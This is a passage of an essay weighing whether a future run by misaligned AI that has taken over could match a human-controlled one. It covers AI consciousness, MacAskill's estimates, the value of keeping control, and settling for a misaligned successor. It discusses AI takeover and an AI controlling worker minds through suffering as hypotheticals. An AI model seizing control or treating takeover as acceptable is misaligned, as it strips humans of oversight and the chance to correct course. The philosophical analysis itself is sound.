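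The critics still need a reason to think that humans would make more of an effort than AIs. They note that some people already care about doing as much good as possible, and that some of the richest give large parts of their fortunes to causes they consider good. Such people might also be able to buy distant galaxies for very little, if most people care mainly about what is on or near Earth. If people with 5% of the wealth ended up using half of all resources to create good lives, the human total would rise to 50,050. An AI civilization that still used 5% of its resources for this purpose would then be worth only about a tenth as much. AIs could make similar deals with one another, but only if some of them wanted to create good lives.

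A toy model illustrates another possible advantage of human control. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, all of which use recognizably human moral ideas. Humans hold 10,000 of them, including Maya's, and the AIs hold a random 10,000. Maya's values are certain to have supporters in the human future but have only a 1% chance of having any in the AIs' future. This is a good reason for Maya to prefer human control if she is sure that she is right. An impartial judge cannot assume that she is, and should ask which future is more likely to include supporters of the correct values, whatever those are. In the model, the human future is better on this measure only if humans are better than chance at finding the correct values. Perhaps we are, because we have felt pleasure and pain and argued about ethics for thousands of years, but an AI that learned from our books would have access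 to the same arguments.

### A rich civilization with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a civilization has marvellous technology and structures more intricate than anything on Earth today, but nobody is conscious, so no one benefits. He compares it to a Disneyland with no children. Such a world could develop gradually and without a takeover, if competition favoured artificial minds that had lost every feature that didn't help them work.

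On most theories of welfare, s would be 0 in this case, unless the machines created other beings who were conscious. (Some preference utilitarians, who think that what matters is whether beings get what they want, might find value in it anyway.)

An unconscious AI civilization could be much worse than an empty planet. If aliens would use 84% of the resources we left behind, and use them as well as we would have, the loss from an asteroid that ended all life on Earth would be only 0.16V. If an unconscious civilization kept the aliens out of the same space, the loss would be V, about six times as much. In that case, a total utilitarian should prefer a nuclear war that killed everyone to a takeover by unconscious machines.

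Nobody can say confidently how likely AI is to be conscious, because there is no agreed theory of consciousness or test for it in machines. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its Claude models have moral status, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. Even if Suleyman is right about current systems, his view may not hold for an AI capable of taking over the world, which could work quite differently.

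Octopuses may also be weak evidence about whether AI would be conscious. Humans and octopuses both evolved with bodies to feed and protect, and consciousness may have helped them do that. If so, an AI that developed without that pressure could become extremely good at achieving its goals without being conscious. Defenders of the neutrality argument reply that engineers who train AI to act in the physical world will subject it to some of the same pressures.

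Consciousness is not all or nothing, so a 70% chance that a misaligned AI would be conscious does not imply that its future is worth 30% less than ours. If the AI were conscious, it might have more intense pleasures than we do, or fit many more hours of experience into each hour on the clock, so s could be above 1 even after we allow for the 30% chance that it would feel nothing.

The calculation also assumes that the minds in the human future would be human, though nearly all the lives in Bostrom's largest estimate are digital. If no machine can ever be conscious, a takeover destroys everything of value in the future, but that future is far smaller than Bostrom's estimate. Anyone who is not certain that machines can't be conscious needs to know whether this particular AI would be conscious or would create others who were, and how a human future would compare. It is not obvious that humans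 would take more care than a misaligned AI over whether the machines they built were conscious. If humans built AI workers as cheaply as possible, cost would decide whether those workers were conscious, as it might in a civilization run by misaligned AI.

Concern about misaligned AI doesn't usually come from contempt for artificial minds. The EA Survey, a regular survey of effective altruists, asked whether most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital or other non-biological minds. About 37% of respondents who rated the risks of AI as a top priority agreed and 30% disagreed, compared with 22% and 47% of all respondents.

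Consciousness could also make the AI's future worse than a sterile universe. Animals seem to have evolved pain because it guides their behaviour. An AI that needed vast numbers of worker minds might give them something similar if that were the most efficient way to control them, and it would have no reason to spare them if it didn't care about suffering. Humans already do something rather like this to chickens in factory farms, so human control is no guarantee against it. But many humans object to factory farms, and an AI indifferent to suffering would have no such critics unless it created them.

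### How good would humans make the future?

The value of s depends as much on what humans would do with the universe as on what the AI would do. In *Better Futures*, a collection of essays for the research organization Forethought, MacAskill (2025) counts both misaligned takeover and extinction as futures worth roughly nothing. He thinks we have a better than 80% chance of avoiding such outcomes this century, but that even if we avoid them, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve.

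If we take his figures as exactly 80% and 10%, removing every risk of a worthless future would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best future. Making every future in which we survive as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill presents this as an illustration, and is less sure that we could do much to improve the futures in which we survive.

His low estimate of the default human future makes it easier for a misaligned AI to match it. If the best future is worth 100 and the human one is worth 10, an AI civilization with a one-in-ten chance of achieving the best future, and otherwise worth nothing, would be just as good in expectation. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse allow that AI systems running society could achieve a near-best future if they converged on the right moral view and were motivated to act on it. A misaligned AI seems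 unlikely to do both, so one in ten may be far too high. At one in a hundred, s would be 0.1. But Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future without moral reflection would be worth less than 1% of the best one, and in that case even a one-in-a-hundred chance would be enough for the AI civilization to match the human future.

### Keeping the choice open

Someone who thinks that the AI's future could easily be as good as ours still has a reason to want aligned AI, because humans could change their minds later. If we stayed in control and eventually concluded that AIs with other values would make better use of the universe, we could let them have it, but we could not reverse a takeover.

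Suppose that the human future is worth 100, and that the AI's future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 120. A takeover is then worth 60 on average. If humans keep control until they know how much the AI's future is worth, and hand over control only if it is better than their own, the future is worth 100 half the time and 120 the other half, or 110 on average. If they never hand over control, it is worth 100.

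Humans who refuse to learn do worse than a takeover if the AI's future might be extremely good. Suppose this future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 300. A takeover is then worth 150 on average, and humans who never hand over control still get only 100. Humans who always handed over control when the AI's future was better would get 200. To do better than the takeover, humans would have to hand over control in more than half of those cases.

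Defenders of neutrality doubt that people would be so open-minded. They add that waiting has drawbacks too, because everyone now alive will die and be replaced by generations with their own values. This is true, but those generations will be able to reconsider their values, which an AI with fixed goals might never do.

Human rulers might also prevent anyone from reconsidering their choices. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a dominant government could give an AI a constitution to enforce permanently. The government would store copies of the AI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from its goals. A dictator might live indefinitely as a digital mind and design citizens who sincerely approved of the regime. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that a single dominant power will arise in the decades after AI reaches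 human level. He also expects dictators to be more likely than most people to be sadists or psychopaths, who might torture their enemies for entertainment. An AI that faithfully served such a person could produce a worse future than an AI that was indifferent to humans.

The value of keeping our options open therefore depends on who is in control and whether they are willing to reconsider their views. MacAskill uses the word *viatopia* for a society that can guide itself towards the best outcomes without yet knowing what they are. He suggests that it would probably face very little existential risk, allow for many moral views, and make major decisions carefully. Aligned AI could help people build such a society or permanently prevent one.

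If aligning AI proved too difficult, we might still be able to choose among misaligned AIs. A thought experiment suggests that some could be good successors. In it, we simulate a planet like Earth until intelligent beings evolve there, and then give them control of our world. They would not share all our values, but they would have acquired theirs in much the same way as we acquired ours. An impartial judge might see little reason to prefer us to them, and we might hope that they would give us control if our positions were reversed. We could test whether they would, and hand over only to beings who passed. Nobody knows how to run such a simulation, and the AI that companies build will come from a very different process.

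Whether to settle for a misaligned successor would depend on the risks of holding out for aligned AI. Suppose the alternative is a gamble between aligned AI and an extinction that leaves nobody to take our place. If there is a 10% chance of extinction, we should prefer the successor only if its future would be more than 90% as good as the future with aligned AI. If its future would be only a quarter as good, we should keep trying for aligned AI unless the chance of extinction is above 75%.
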